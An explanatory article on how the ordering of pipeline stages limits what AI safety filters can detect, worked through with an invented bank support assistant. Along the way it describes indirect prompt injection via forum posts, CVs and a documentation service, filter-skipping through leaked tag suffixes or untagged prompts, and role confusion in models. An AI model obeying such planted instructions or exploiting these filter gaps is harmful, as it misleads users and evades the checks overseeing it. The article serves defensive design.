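# How the order of processing stages changes what AI safety filters can see

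## How an AI application prepares a request and where its safety filters sit

A safety filter is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI system and allows, blocks or edits it. Vendors also call it a guardrail. Companies put these filters around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, mainly to stop harmful requests and catch harmful answers.

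In many applications, the filter and the model are only two of several programs that handle a request. Others may translate the message, hide personal data, look up documents, and combine everything into one long text. Each step that adds, removes, rewrites or checks text is a stage, and the ordered series of stages is the application's pipeline. The order matters for safety because a filter can check only the text that exists when it runs, so it misses anything that an earlier stage removed or a later stage adds.

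### What the model receives

A large language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it produces an answer by predicting one token after another. Chat models work the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, a conversation reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, usually with special markers that show where one speaker stops and another starts. Models learn these markers in training, and two models trained from the same base model can use different ones. A developer who uses the wrong markers gets much worse answers. If the developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, some models will continue the user's message instead of answering it.

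Text from several authors therefore ends up in one sequence. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sorts messages by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold the results of programs such as a web search. The rules also rank these sources. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions inside them unless a higher-ranking message says otherwise. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe concern other matters, such as how models should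 relate to teenagers.)

The labels are limited evidence of where text came from, because the application sets them. OpenAI describes the user role as containing end users' input and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A developer can also send assistant messages that the model did not write. The provenance of a passage, meaning the record of who or what supplied it, can therefore be unclear by the time the model receives it.

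Nothing in the model's architecture enforces the ranking either. Models learn it in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instructions, attributes this to the lack of a hard boundary between instructions and data, since trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers of the same network.

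### The stages, and a bank's support assistant

Suppose that a bank in Portugal runs a support assistant whose instructions and documents are in English. Marta Oliveira, a customer, writes in Portuguese to ask about a fee, and she gives her name and account number. The application handles her message in these stages:

- *Translation* turns the message into the language that the later stages use, here English. A second translation turns the answer back into Portuguese.
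- *Masking* replaces personal data with placeholders. Marta's name becomes NAME-1 and her account number ACCOUNT-1, and the application keeps a private table that matches each placeholder to the original.
- *Retrieval* fetches documents that bear on the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them. In this case it finds the bank's fee schedule and a post that another customer wrote on the bank's public help forum.
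- *Templating* inserts the message and the documents into a prompt template, a fixed text that the developer wrote in advance. The result is the assembled prompt, the complete text that goes to the main model.
- An *input filter* checks text on its way to the model.
- The *model* generates an answer from the assembled prompt.
- An *output filter* checks the answer on its way to the customer.
- *Unmasking* uses the private table to put the original name and number back.

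Masking protects privacy. It does not determine whether a request is harmful, and a harmful request is still harmful after the names are removed. But practitioners often class masking as a safety measure. For example, *guardscope* (2026), a paper about controls on AI systems that take actions, counts Presidio, a tool that detects and redacts sensitive data, among the guardrails.

Templating often adds the earlier conversation too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates retrieval with a financial assistant. The assistant's prompt contains the developer's instruction to be concise, an earlier question about one company's income, the answer, two retrieved financial documents and a new question about "their" cash flow. Only the earlier turns show which company "their" refers to, so anyone who checked the new question alone would have to guess.

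The table shows Marta's message as it moves through the bank's pipeline. The last column marks where an engineer could put a filter. The two filters have no rows because they don't change text they allow.

| Stage | Text after the stage | Filter that could sit here |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives | Olá, sou a Marta Oliveira, conta 4471-0926. Porque é que paguei 12 € por uma transferência? | Input filter on the original message |
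| Translation | Hello, I am Marta Oliveira, account 4471-0926. Why did I pay €12 for a transfer? | Input filter on the English message |
| Masking | Hello, I am NAME-1, account ACCOUNT-1. Why did I pay €12 for a transfer? | Input filter on the masked message |
| Retrieval | The masked message, plus two documents. Fee schedule: "Transfers outside the euro area cost €12." Forum post: "I paid €12 too, for a transfer to Brazil." | Input filter on the documents, with or without the message |
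| Templating | You are the bank's support assistant. Answer the question using only the documents. Documents: Transfers outside the euro area cost €12. I paid €12 too, for a transfer to Brazil. Question: Hello, I am NAME-1, account ACCOUNT-1. Why did I pay €12 for a transfer? | Input filter on the assembled prompt |
| Model | Hello, NAME-1. The bank charges €12 for a transfer outside the euro area. | Output filter on the English answer |
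| Translation back | Olá, NAME-1. O banco cobra 12 € por uma transferência para fora da zona euro. | Output filter on the Portuguese answer |
| Unmasking | Olá, Marta Oliveira. O banco cobra 12 € por uma transferência para fora da zona euro. | Output filter on the final answer |

The bank could order these stages differently. For instance, it could mask before translating, or unmask the answer before translating it back. The template in the table also runs the fee schedule and the forum post together without labels. A more careful template would label each one, so that the model and any later filter could at least distinguish the bank's sentence from the forum post's.

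Why not put a filter at all eight points? Mostly because the customer has to wait for each one. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the delay for the usual layout, with one filter before the model and one after it, as a sum:

delay = input filter time + model time + output filter time + 2 × network time

The terms add up because later steps depend on earlier ones. The output filter cannot check an answer until the model has finished it, and each filter that runs as an outside service requires a separate network call. Each additional filter in the same chain would add another term to the sum.

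Some designs shorten the user's wait by checking the answer in parts. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a separate program, called Guard, between the user and the model. Guard filters every request and every answer independently. It can wait for the complete answer and run all its checks at once, or it can check each sentence as the model finishes it and send it on immediately. The second method is faster, but Guard releases the earlier sentences before it has seen the later ones.

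### Rules and guard models

The simplest filters are rules, which compare text with fixed patterns such as a list of forbidden words or the format of a card number. Rules are fast, and an engineer can tell exactly why one fired, but they catch only what their author anticipated. *SoK* (2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions), distinguishes rules from classifiers and statistical tests, which handle new attempts better, and from filters that use a large language model to judge the text.

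A guard model is a language model used as a safety filter, trained or prompted to label text safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Guard models differ in how they get their standard of what is unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional safety classifier infers a policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy along with the content to classify, and return a verdict and their reasoning. Developers can therefore revise the policy without retraining the model.

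That flexibility takes computing time, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In some areas, including biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses both. Small, fast classifiers pick out the texts that touch on the subject, and a slower reasoning model reviews them. A text that the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model.

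Rules and guard models can check only what the application sends them. The same guard model can classify a single message, an answer or a whole conversation, and the developer decides which. The view of a filter or model is the exact text and labels it receives. An excellent guard model may do worse than a mediocre one that has a better view.

### Why the filter runs outside the model

Some safeguards don't require a separate filter. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an application's builder can add further prohibitions to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the assembled prompt. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, advises against relying on either. Training can be effective but isn't guaranteed to work, and a later part of the prompt can undermine the system prompt.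 OWASP prefers an independent system that inspects the output to determine whether the model has complied.

External filters are also practical because a bank that rents a model from another company can usually see only the model's inputs and outputs. Khatri and colleagues argue for a rival method that reads the model's internal activity, but they concede that external filters are the best available option when that activity is inaccessible.

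A filter that runs outside the model may still share its weaknesses. NIST warns that attackers can target detection models too, and that these models may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. A guard model is therefore the wrong tool for some decisions. OWASP recommends enforcing permissions with deterministic controls that people can audit. In the bank's case, ordinary program code should decide whether Marta may see an account, regardless of how any language model classifies her message.

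### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Instructions and data share one sequence, so anyone who can add text to it can try to instruct the model. This is called prompt injection, and its two forms enter the pipeline at different places.

In direct prompt injection, the user writes instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer might tell the bank's assistant to ignore the rules in its template. The attack is in the user's message, so it is present from the first row of the table.

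In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions sit in a document, email, web page or tool result that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never notice the text. NIST likewise says that a third party mounts the attack and that the victim is often the user. At the bank, an attacker can put instructions in the forum post, since anyone can write one and Marta doesn't know that the assistant will read it.

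Security specialists disagree about whether to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. NIST makes the comparison, but David C considers it dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. A developer can send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never executes the input. Language models have no equivalent, and he thinks they may never get one. Both accounts trace the problem to the mixing of instructions and data, but if David C is right, filters can only make prompt injection rarer or less damaging, not rule it out.

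A filter's position also affects whether it can detect indirect injection. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of flaws in the tools that models call, observes that the planted text often looks harmless and becomes malicious only in combination with the model's task. A filter that receives the forum post without the template and the question may therefore miss the attack. According to the same study, an attack succeeds only if the attacker controls some of the external data and the instructions survive the application's processing until they reach the model. This processing includes translation, masking and retrieval, so a stage can accidentally weaken an attack or pass it intact to a point that no filter covers.

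Even a filter in the right place may detect less than its owner thinks. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack. A detector on the input can show that the forum post contains an instruction, but not whether the model will follow it. An output filter can check the model's answer, but if it receives only the answer, it has no record of where an odd sentence came from.

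At the bank, a filter on Marta's original message has her exact words but not the forum post. A filter on the assembled prompt has the post, but by then the application has translated her message, removed her name and added the bank's instructions around it. The choice of position therefore depends on what information about the request a filter would have, and what it would lack, at the stage in each row of the table.

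## What a filter sees, and three ways that order hides things from it

Each stage of a pipeline works like a mathematical function, taking an input and returning an output that becomes the next stage's input. We can therefore say exactly which requests a filter at a given position cannot tell apart, however good the filter is.

### Views and blind spots

Let x stand for everything that bears on a request: the user's message, the documents that retrieval will fetch for it, and who wrote each piece of text. Let T1, T2, …, Tn be the stages that run before the main model, in order. After k stages, the application holds

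Tk(… T2(T1(x)) …)

Some of that is text in the pipeline, and some may still be outside it, like the forum post that the bank's assistant hasn't yet retrieved. Vk(x) is the view of a filter that runs after stage k, which is all or part of the text and labels in the pipeline at that point. The model's view is the text and labels after all n stages. For an output filter, the model is one more stage.

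A filter assigns a verdict, allow or block, to every possible view. It has a blind spot if a harmful request x and a harmless request y produce the same view, Vk(x) = Vk(y). Here, a request is harmful if a person who knew everything about it would want to block it.

A better filter can't remove a blind spot, because a filter's verdict depends only on its view. If two requests that need different verdicts produce the same view, the filter gives both the same verdict, and one is wrong. This is true whether the filter is a list of forbidden words or the strongest language model. Random decisions don't help either, because the filter would block both requests with the same probability.

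Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe a realistic case in which an email asks a user's AI assistant to confirm that a contract has arrived. The assistant should send the confirmation if the user has told it to reply to such emails, but not if she has only asked for a summary of her inbox. A filter that receives the email without her instruction can't distinguish these cases. The same problem arises when an email claims that a department head has approved a payment, since the claim reads the same whether or not it is true. Rejecting all such claims would block the honest ones, while accepting them all would let the false ones through. The argument is informal, and it applies only while the assistant has no way to verify the claim, such as through a call to the department head.

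Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove a general version for programs that approve or reject an AI agent's actions. In their example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. She edits the form just before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. The guard program receives the same information as it would have without the edit, so it must make the same decision in both cases. They write that "more computation over the unchanged trace cannot reveal the unrecorded edit". A second service that reports edits solves the problem. Their theorem shows that a guard can accept all the acceptable actions and no others exactly when situations that look the same to it always call for the same decision.

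An experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows the difference between thinking harder and having more information. Nine language models read transcripts in which an assistant had given a customer a personal detail, and had to decide whether the detail belonged to that customer or another. Xu drew both people's details from the same small pool and assigned them at random, so the transcript contained no clue. All nine models scored at chance. Xu then told the models to imagine a second run of the assistant, with the other customer's data changed, and to compare the two answers. They averaged 50.4%, and the answer they imagined matched the true one only 1.2% of the time. When Xu actually reran the assistant and gave them the result along with the comparison rule, the average rose to 90.0%.

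### Text that arrives after the check

The simplest way to create a blind spot is to run the filter before retrieval and templating have added the rest of the prompt.

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests, and 20 of them are harmful. In 8 of those, the customer's own message is harmful. In the other 12, the customer asks an ordinary question, and the harm is in a document the assistant retrieves, such as a forum post with planted instructions. The bank's only filter checks the customer's message, so it can catch at most 8 of the 20, even if it judges every message correctly.

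The filter could catch some of the other 12 only by blocking ordinary questions, which would also block harmless customers who ask the same things. The bank might not notice the problem from its statistics, because a filter that catches the 8 and allows everything else is right about 988 of the 1,000 requests, or 98.8%, while it misses 60% of the harmful ones.

### Information removed before the check

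A stage can also delete the detail that makes a request harmful. In a second invented example, ten customers ask the bank's assistant for a person's address. Seven give their own names, to check whether the bank has their new address, and three give a former partner's name. The masking stage replaces every name with NAME-1, so a filter placed after it receives the same sentence ten times: "What address do you have for NAME-1?"

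Any fixed rule now either misses the 3 harmful requests or blocks the 7 harmless ones. Deciding each request by coin toss would, on average, miss 1.5 harmful requests and block 3.5 harmless ones. The bank can only decide which mistake is worse. If it considers a miss more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful block (7 divided by 3), it should block all ten.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a paper on checks for automated systems with incomplete information, proves that no rule for admitting actions escapes this kind of limit, so the filter alone can't solve the problem. The paper adds that a system can still be safe if it takes only actions that are acceptable in all the cases it can't tell apart. For example, the bank's assistant could direct all ten customers to the profile page behind their own login, where each would see only their own address.

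Masking does damage when it makes two requests that should get different verdicts identical. This doesn't happen when the harm has nothing to do with the masked details. Marta's question about her €12 fee, for example, is harmless with or without her name.

The record of who wrote what can disappear in the same way. Suppose the forum post had contained the sentence "The bank has dropped this fee until June." The assistant should repeat that sentence to Marta if the bank published it, but not if a stranger posted it. The bank's template doesn't label its documents, so the assembled prompt is the same in both cases. A filter on that prompt has the full text but can't tell who wrote the sentence.

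Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make a similar argument about the inside of a language model in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "fee" gets the same numbers whether the bank or a stranger wrote it. They prove that when trusted and untrusted text can produce the same representation, nobody can identify the writer from it without error. This overlap is obvious for single tokens, but in later layers a token's representation also reflects the text around it, and there they assume the overlap instead of proving it. The result does not rule out designs that keep the record of authorship outside the shared text or decide permissions in a separate program.

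The application usually had that record a moment earlier, because it fetched the documents itself. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which proposes a model with built-in labels for sources, assumes that the application already handles each source separately before it builds the prompt, and that a defender cannot count on the model to work out the source from the content.

### Text that a later stage changes

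Even if a filter receives all the text, a later stage may alter it. Suppose a customer writes "Do not close my account" in Portuguese. A filter checks the message and allows it, but the translation stage then drops the word "not". The model receives an instruction to close the account that no filter has checked.

In this case, unlike the other two, the filter's view determines what the model will receive, provided the translation program always turns the same Portuguese sentence into the same English one. The filter has the information it needs but checks the wrong version of the text, and it would find the mistake if it ran the translation program itself. A later change creates a blind spot in the strict sense only when it depends on something outside the filter's view. For example, some translation programs choose among possible wordings at random, and a supplier may update its program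 without telling the bank.

The practical result is much the same, because nobody builds a filter that simulates every later stage. But the problem is easier to fix, because the bank can run the filter on the translated text, or both before and after translation, without finding any new information about the request.

### Errors that a better filter could fix

Filters also make ordinary mistakes, where the filter sees enough to decide correctly but still gets it wrong. Engineers need to distinguish these mistakes from blind spots because a better filter helps only with the mistakes.

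Xu measured both kinds with one test. In some transcripts the leaked detail was of the wrong type, as when the assistant tells a customer that the delivery address is "O+", a blood group. A 20-line program that checked whether each value was of the right type scored 100% on these, while the nine language models averaged 60.9%. In a separate comparison, Xu told the models what to check for, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Scores on the coin-toss transcripts stayed at chance even with this advice. The models were old for 2026, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may well do better on the wrong-type transcripts, though they can't do better on the coin-toss ones.

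The scores here are balanced accuracy: the average of the share of harmful cases that a filter blocks and the share of harmless cases that it allows. Xu uses a classical result from statistics to give its upper limit for any filter:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the views of harmful requests differ from those of harmless ones. It is 0 if both groups produce each view equally often and 1 if they have no views in common.

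In the bank's 1,000 requests, 8 of the 20 harmful ones have a message that no harmless customer would send. If the other 12 have the same mix of messages as the harmless requests, TV is 8/20, or 0.4, and no filter that sees only the message can have a balanced accuracy above 70%. Suppose the bank's actual filter blocks 5 of the 20 harmful requests (25%) and wrongly blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, allowing the other 95%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 25% and 95%, or 60%. Of the 40 points it loses, 30 are due to its position and 10 to its own mistakes, so a better filter in the same place could gain at most 10 points.

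The line between the two kinds of failure is less clear in practice than in the formula. A view may contain the answer, yet no filter could extract it in a reasonable time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are harmful prompts and answers that no efficient filter outside the model can reliably detect. The formula's upper limit ignores computing time, so a real filter may be unable to reach it. Engineers also don't usually know TV for real traffic. Xu could calculate it only because the experiment generated the transcripts from known rules.

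### When swapping two stages matters

The order of two stages doesn't always affect the result. If A and B both rewrite text, an engineer can swap them as long as A(B(t)) = B(A(t)) for every text t. Removing double spaces and lowercasing satisfy this condition. Lowercasing and masking names may not, because a masking tool that recognises names by their capitals will miss them if it runs after lowercasing.

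The order of a check and a rewriting stage makes no difference as long as the rewriting never changes the check's verdict. In another invented example, the bank has old leaflets that promise "guaranteed" returns. It doesn't want its assistant to repeat the promise, so a rule blocks any document that contains the word. Another stage rejoins words that a line break has split. One leaflet has "guaran-" at the end of a line and "teed" at the start of the next.

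The rule blocks the leaflet only if the tidying stage runs first. If the rule runs first, it misses the word, and the tidying stage then joins the word together and passes it to the model. If the tidying stage only reduced double spaces to single ones, the order would make no difference, since a single word contains no spaces. It would matter if the rule looked for the phrase "guaranteed returns", because a double space between the words would prevent a match. An engineer therefore has to check each pair of stages, and check again whenever someone changes the rule.

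A stage that only rewrites text gives the same output for the same input, so it can make two different requests identical but can't separate two identical ones. Only a stage that adds information, such as retrieval, can separate them. Moving a filter later therefore removes a blind spot only if the filter passes a stage that adds information. Moving it past a rewriting stage can still help a crude rule, as with the leaflet.

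Some software enforces the order. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI operators in simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrails that run in a fixed sequence. It checks where a message came from, classifies the message, and then applies its policy. A lock that stops the operator from silencing certain alarms comes late in the sequence, after an AI adviser that can veto actions, so that nobody can silence those alarms by overriding the adviser. The simulator refuses to start if a user switches on a guardrail without another that it depends on.

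### The same mistake in older software

Programmers made errors of this kind long before language models existed. The US non-profit MITRE runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. Three of its entries concern checks that run too soon.

The broadest is MITRE's *CWE-179*, on early validation. A program checks its input, then applies a protective step that changes the input into something dangerous that the check would have caught. According to the entry, this flaw comes from badly built defences, so it may become more common as more programmers try to write secure code. Most reported cases involve file paths, but the idea "applies whenever validation occurs".

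MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that validate input before canonicalizing it (converting different ways of writing the same thing to one standard form). In the catalogue's example, a program accepts only file paths that begin with the name of a safe folder. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can start with the safe folder and then leave it. Such a path passes the check, and the program then resolves it to a location outside the folder. MITRE advises converting the input to its standard form before checking it, and converting it only once.

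MITRE's *CWE-181* describes programs that validate input before filtering it, where "filter" means deleting unwanted characters. The example script rejects folder names with two dots in a row and then deletes any tildes. A name with a tilde between the dots passes the check, and the deletion then brings the dots together. The same sequence of events occurred with the bank's leaflet. MITRE describes the category as "probably under-studied".

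MITRE's *CWE-367* describes a related timing flaw, in which a resource changes between the time a program checks it and the time the program uses it. For example, a program with administrator rights confirms that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by its name. An attacker who puts a different file under that name between the two steps can make the program alter a file that the attacker has no right to touch. MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check. If that isn't possible, shortening the time between check and use makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the flaw.

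In an AI pipeline, the bank might check each forum post once, when someone submits it, but retrieve the current version whenever a customer asks a question. The author could edit the post after the check. Because this edit happens outside the pipeline and can come at any time, testing the stages in order may never reveal the problem.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw in AI agents, which often read something with one tool and act on it with another. They took 66 tasks with at least two tool calls from an existing test environment and judged by hand that 56 of them left a gap between the check and the action. These 56 are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. They also merged pairs of tools so that the check and the action ran as one operation, which cut the average gap in one setting from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They argue that the traditional remedies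 are hard to transfer to agents because those remedies assume that a program follows a fixed path, whereas an agent makes a new plan for each request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the subject.

### Where the comparison fails

MITRE advises converting input to a standard form before checking it. This works for file paths because a path has a standard form, but ordinary language has none. People can phrase one request in countless ways, and no program reduces them all to a single sentence. Pant and colleagues point out that the same request can also arrive in another language or in an encoding such as base64, and that training on a finite number of versions cannot guarantee the same treatment for the rest. Alglave and Cousot add that standard forms require every expression to belong to exactly one class, but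 the possible readings of a piece of prose may overlap, so an ambiguous sentence would need two standard forms.

Developers can still follow the advice in part. Decoding base64 is exact, so it makes sense to do it before the check. Translating everything into English doesn't produce a standard form, because two good translators will write different English sentences for the same text.

The advice to check last also fails for masking. MITRE's three entries concern steps that make input more dangerous, but masking removes information that a filter might need. The bank in the address example should therefore check the request before it masks the names. With retrieval, the filter has to run after the documents arrive. A single filter can't meet both requirements in a pipeline that masks before it retrieves.

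Finally, the meaning of a sentence depends on its context, whereas a path is forbidden or permitted regardless of what surrounds it. A command in a retrieved document may be an attack, or it may be part of the instructions the user asked for. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) therefore gives its filter the user's task as well as the document, so that it can remove planted commands and leave the relevant ones. Extra context could only help a perfect filter, which would ignore whatever it didn't need, but actual guard models are less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that one guard model reversed about 15% of its verdicts on answers when retrieved documents were added to its input.

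## Prompt templates: filtering the user's message or the assembled prompt

The bank's template combines the bank's instructions, the two documents and Marta's question into one prompt. An engineer can put a filter before this step, where it checks only what Marta wrote, or after it, where it checks everything the model will receive. The engineer can also filter after this step but label each part of the prompt with its source.

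The raw message is the easiest text to judge because it is short, one person wrote it, and any attempt in it to give the model new rules is suspicious. But a filter that checks only this message misses everything the application adds later, such as the forum post.

A filter on the assembled prompt receives both the forum post and the bank's own instructions. Those instructions include a command to the model, "Answer the question using only the documents", so a filter that blocked every prompt containing a command would block every request.

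The bank could build a filter for its own template. The template's instructions are the same each time, so the filter could ignore them and treat any other command as suspect. But most companies use a vendor's filter, which has to work for many applications with different templates. One developer may put a sentence in a template that a user types into another application, and if the rest of the prompt also matches, the filter can't tell whether the developer or the user wrote it. Labels that correctly mark who wrote each part of the prompt give the filter that information.

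### Why developers' instructions and attacks look alike

*Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also uses a bank as its example. The developer's instruction tells the model that it is a banking assistant and should help users with banking. In the attack, a user tells the model that it is a chemistry expert and should help users with chemicals. The two instructions are worded almost the same way and differ mainly in who wrote them, so AWS tells developers to mark the user's part of the prompt.

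Ordinary requests have the same problem. In the Microsoft paper *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) give the example of an instruction to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which may be harmless if the user typed it but an attack if it was in a document. They also warn that a model may accidentally carry out instructions meant for a human reader. For example, if a bank leaflet tells customers to cancel a lost card immediately, an assistant might try to cancel Marta's card even though nobody intended an attack.

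Chat models already receive markers that label each speaker's text, but they don't reliably go by them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When they marked user-style text as a tool result, the probes still classified most of it as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

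A guard model is also a language model, so it may make the same mistake if it receives the labels as part of the text. Labels are more dependable when ordinary program code reads them and decides which text goes to which filter. Amazon and Microsoft offer versions of this.

### Input tags in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models, and Bedrock Guardrails is its set of filters. One filter looks for harmful content, such as hate or violence. Another looks for prompt attacks, which include jailbreaks and attempts to override or extract the developer's instructions. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how a developer can limit the filters to part of a prompt:

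1. The application chooses a suffix of 1 to 20 letters and digits.
2. It puts an opening tag before the text that it wants checked and a closing tag after it. Each tag combines a name that AWS reserves for this purpose with the suffix. The application can tag several passages, but it can't put one tagged passage inside another.
3. It sends the prompt to Bedrock, with the suffix in a separate settings field.
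4. The filters check the text inside the tags and skip everything else.

If the prompt has no tags, the filters check all of it, with one exception. AWS warns that the prompt-attack filter doesn't run on untagged prompts that an application sends through InvokeModel or its streaming version, the two operations that use these tags. A developer who turns this filter on but forgets the tags may not notice that it isn't running, because the harmful-content filter still works.

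The table applies these rules to the bank's assembled prompt.

| What the bank tags | What the harmful-content filter checks | What the prompt-attack filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | Nothing |
| Marta's question | The question | The question |
| The question and the forum post | Both | Both |
| The whole prompt | The whole prompt | The whole prompt, including the bank's own instructions |

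AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, a user who learned it could end the tagged passage early, and the filters would skip the rest of the message. A random suffix of eight lowercase letters and digits has 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values, and a correct guess would work for only one request.

Applications can also use Converse, an operation that takes a conversation as separate messages. Here the developer marks blocks of content instead of writing tags. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, if any block in the messages is marked, the guardrail skips the unmarked ones. It checks the system prompt only if the prompt also contains a marked block, and it doesn't check tool results.

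AWS illustrates this with a user who asks for a playlist of heavy metal songs. The developer marks the request but not the sentence before it, which tells the model to answer only with a list. The log then shows that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters. A bank could monitor this figure to see how much of its traffic the filters skip. However, AWS states in the same guide that a filter for forbidden words still checks unmarked text, so a developer should test each filter separately.

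Tags also let each application's developers decide what the filters check, which a company's security team may not want. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, told administrators they could stop teams from using tags to bypass a company-wide guardrail by setting it to ignore the tags. AWS has since deprecated that setting, as its *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration* records, and replaced it with a choice between two modes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a comprehensive mode, which checks everything regardless of tags and which AWS calls "the safer default", and a selective mode, which follows the tags and is for companies that trust their developers to tag the right text.

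Administrators can set the mode separately for system prompts and for messages. The sample configuration in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* uses selective mode for system prompts and comprehensive mode for messages. This would suit the bank, because the filters would skip its standing instructions, which might otherwise look like an attack, and check all of the messages. But the filters would also skip anything else in an untagged system prompt, including the forum post if the bank's template inserted it there.

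### Whether search results come from trusted sources

AWS's guide to tags suggests that developers may need to check only the user's question, because they wrote the system prompt and "search results are from trusted sources". This is reasonable for the bank's fee schedule, which its own staff wrote, but wrong for the forum post, even though the same retrieval stage fetched both and the forum is on the bank's website.

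Technical documentation services can also pass an attacker's instructions to an AI system. Context7 supplies AI coding assistants with up-to-date documentation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, versions up to 2.1.2 also passed on custom instructions without sanitizing them. An attacker could use these instructions to make a connected assistant leak passwords or delete files when it requested routine documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes the service as "a trusted documentation channel" with more than 8 million downloads. A filter that checked only the programmer's question could not have caught such an attack.

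Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known phrasings of planted instructions and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The true number is probably higher, since a search for known phrasings misses new ones.

About 81% of these instructions came from the site's own operator and only 2% from comments and other user posts. A company that trusted website owners and checked only their visitors' comments would have missed most of them. Many weren't aimed at AI assistants' users. Some operators wanted to protect their content from AI systems or detect bots, while others wanted to improve their reputation. In a larger set that included pages from two other sources, about 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a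 browser doesn't display, so an employee who approved a page by reading it would not have found them.

The instructions usually failed. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, and the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. This is evidence against templates like the bank's, which paste documents in as plain text.

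AWS gives stricter advice in its guidance on agents, where it calls retrieved content "the most commonly missed surface" and recommends checking all of it for prompt attacks before the agent receives it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a developer takes "trusted" to mean that the company controls everyone who can change the text, which is true of few collections of web pages.

Checking everything can cause many false alarms, however. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the results. Because an agent usually needs several results to finish a task, this would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The same detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so the bank would not have discovered the problem by testing on web pages. Another detector,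 from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the AgentDojo results. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the detector, and the bank would need to measure it on its own documents.

### Microsoft's message roles and document delimiters

According to Microsoft's documentation for the classic version of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, the safety system reads the roles that chat applications already assign to messages. It checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can also check it for prompt attacks. The system has normally checked earlier messages already, because each was once the latest.

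Documents need an extra label because an application may insert them into a user message or a system message. The developer surrounds each document with delimiters, which consist of three quotation marks and a "documents" tag at either end. The delimiters make two more checks available. One looks for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls indirect attacks, and the other tests groundedness, which is whether the documents support the model's answer. Microsoft lists document formatting as a requirement for the indirect attack check, which doesn't work without the delimiters.

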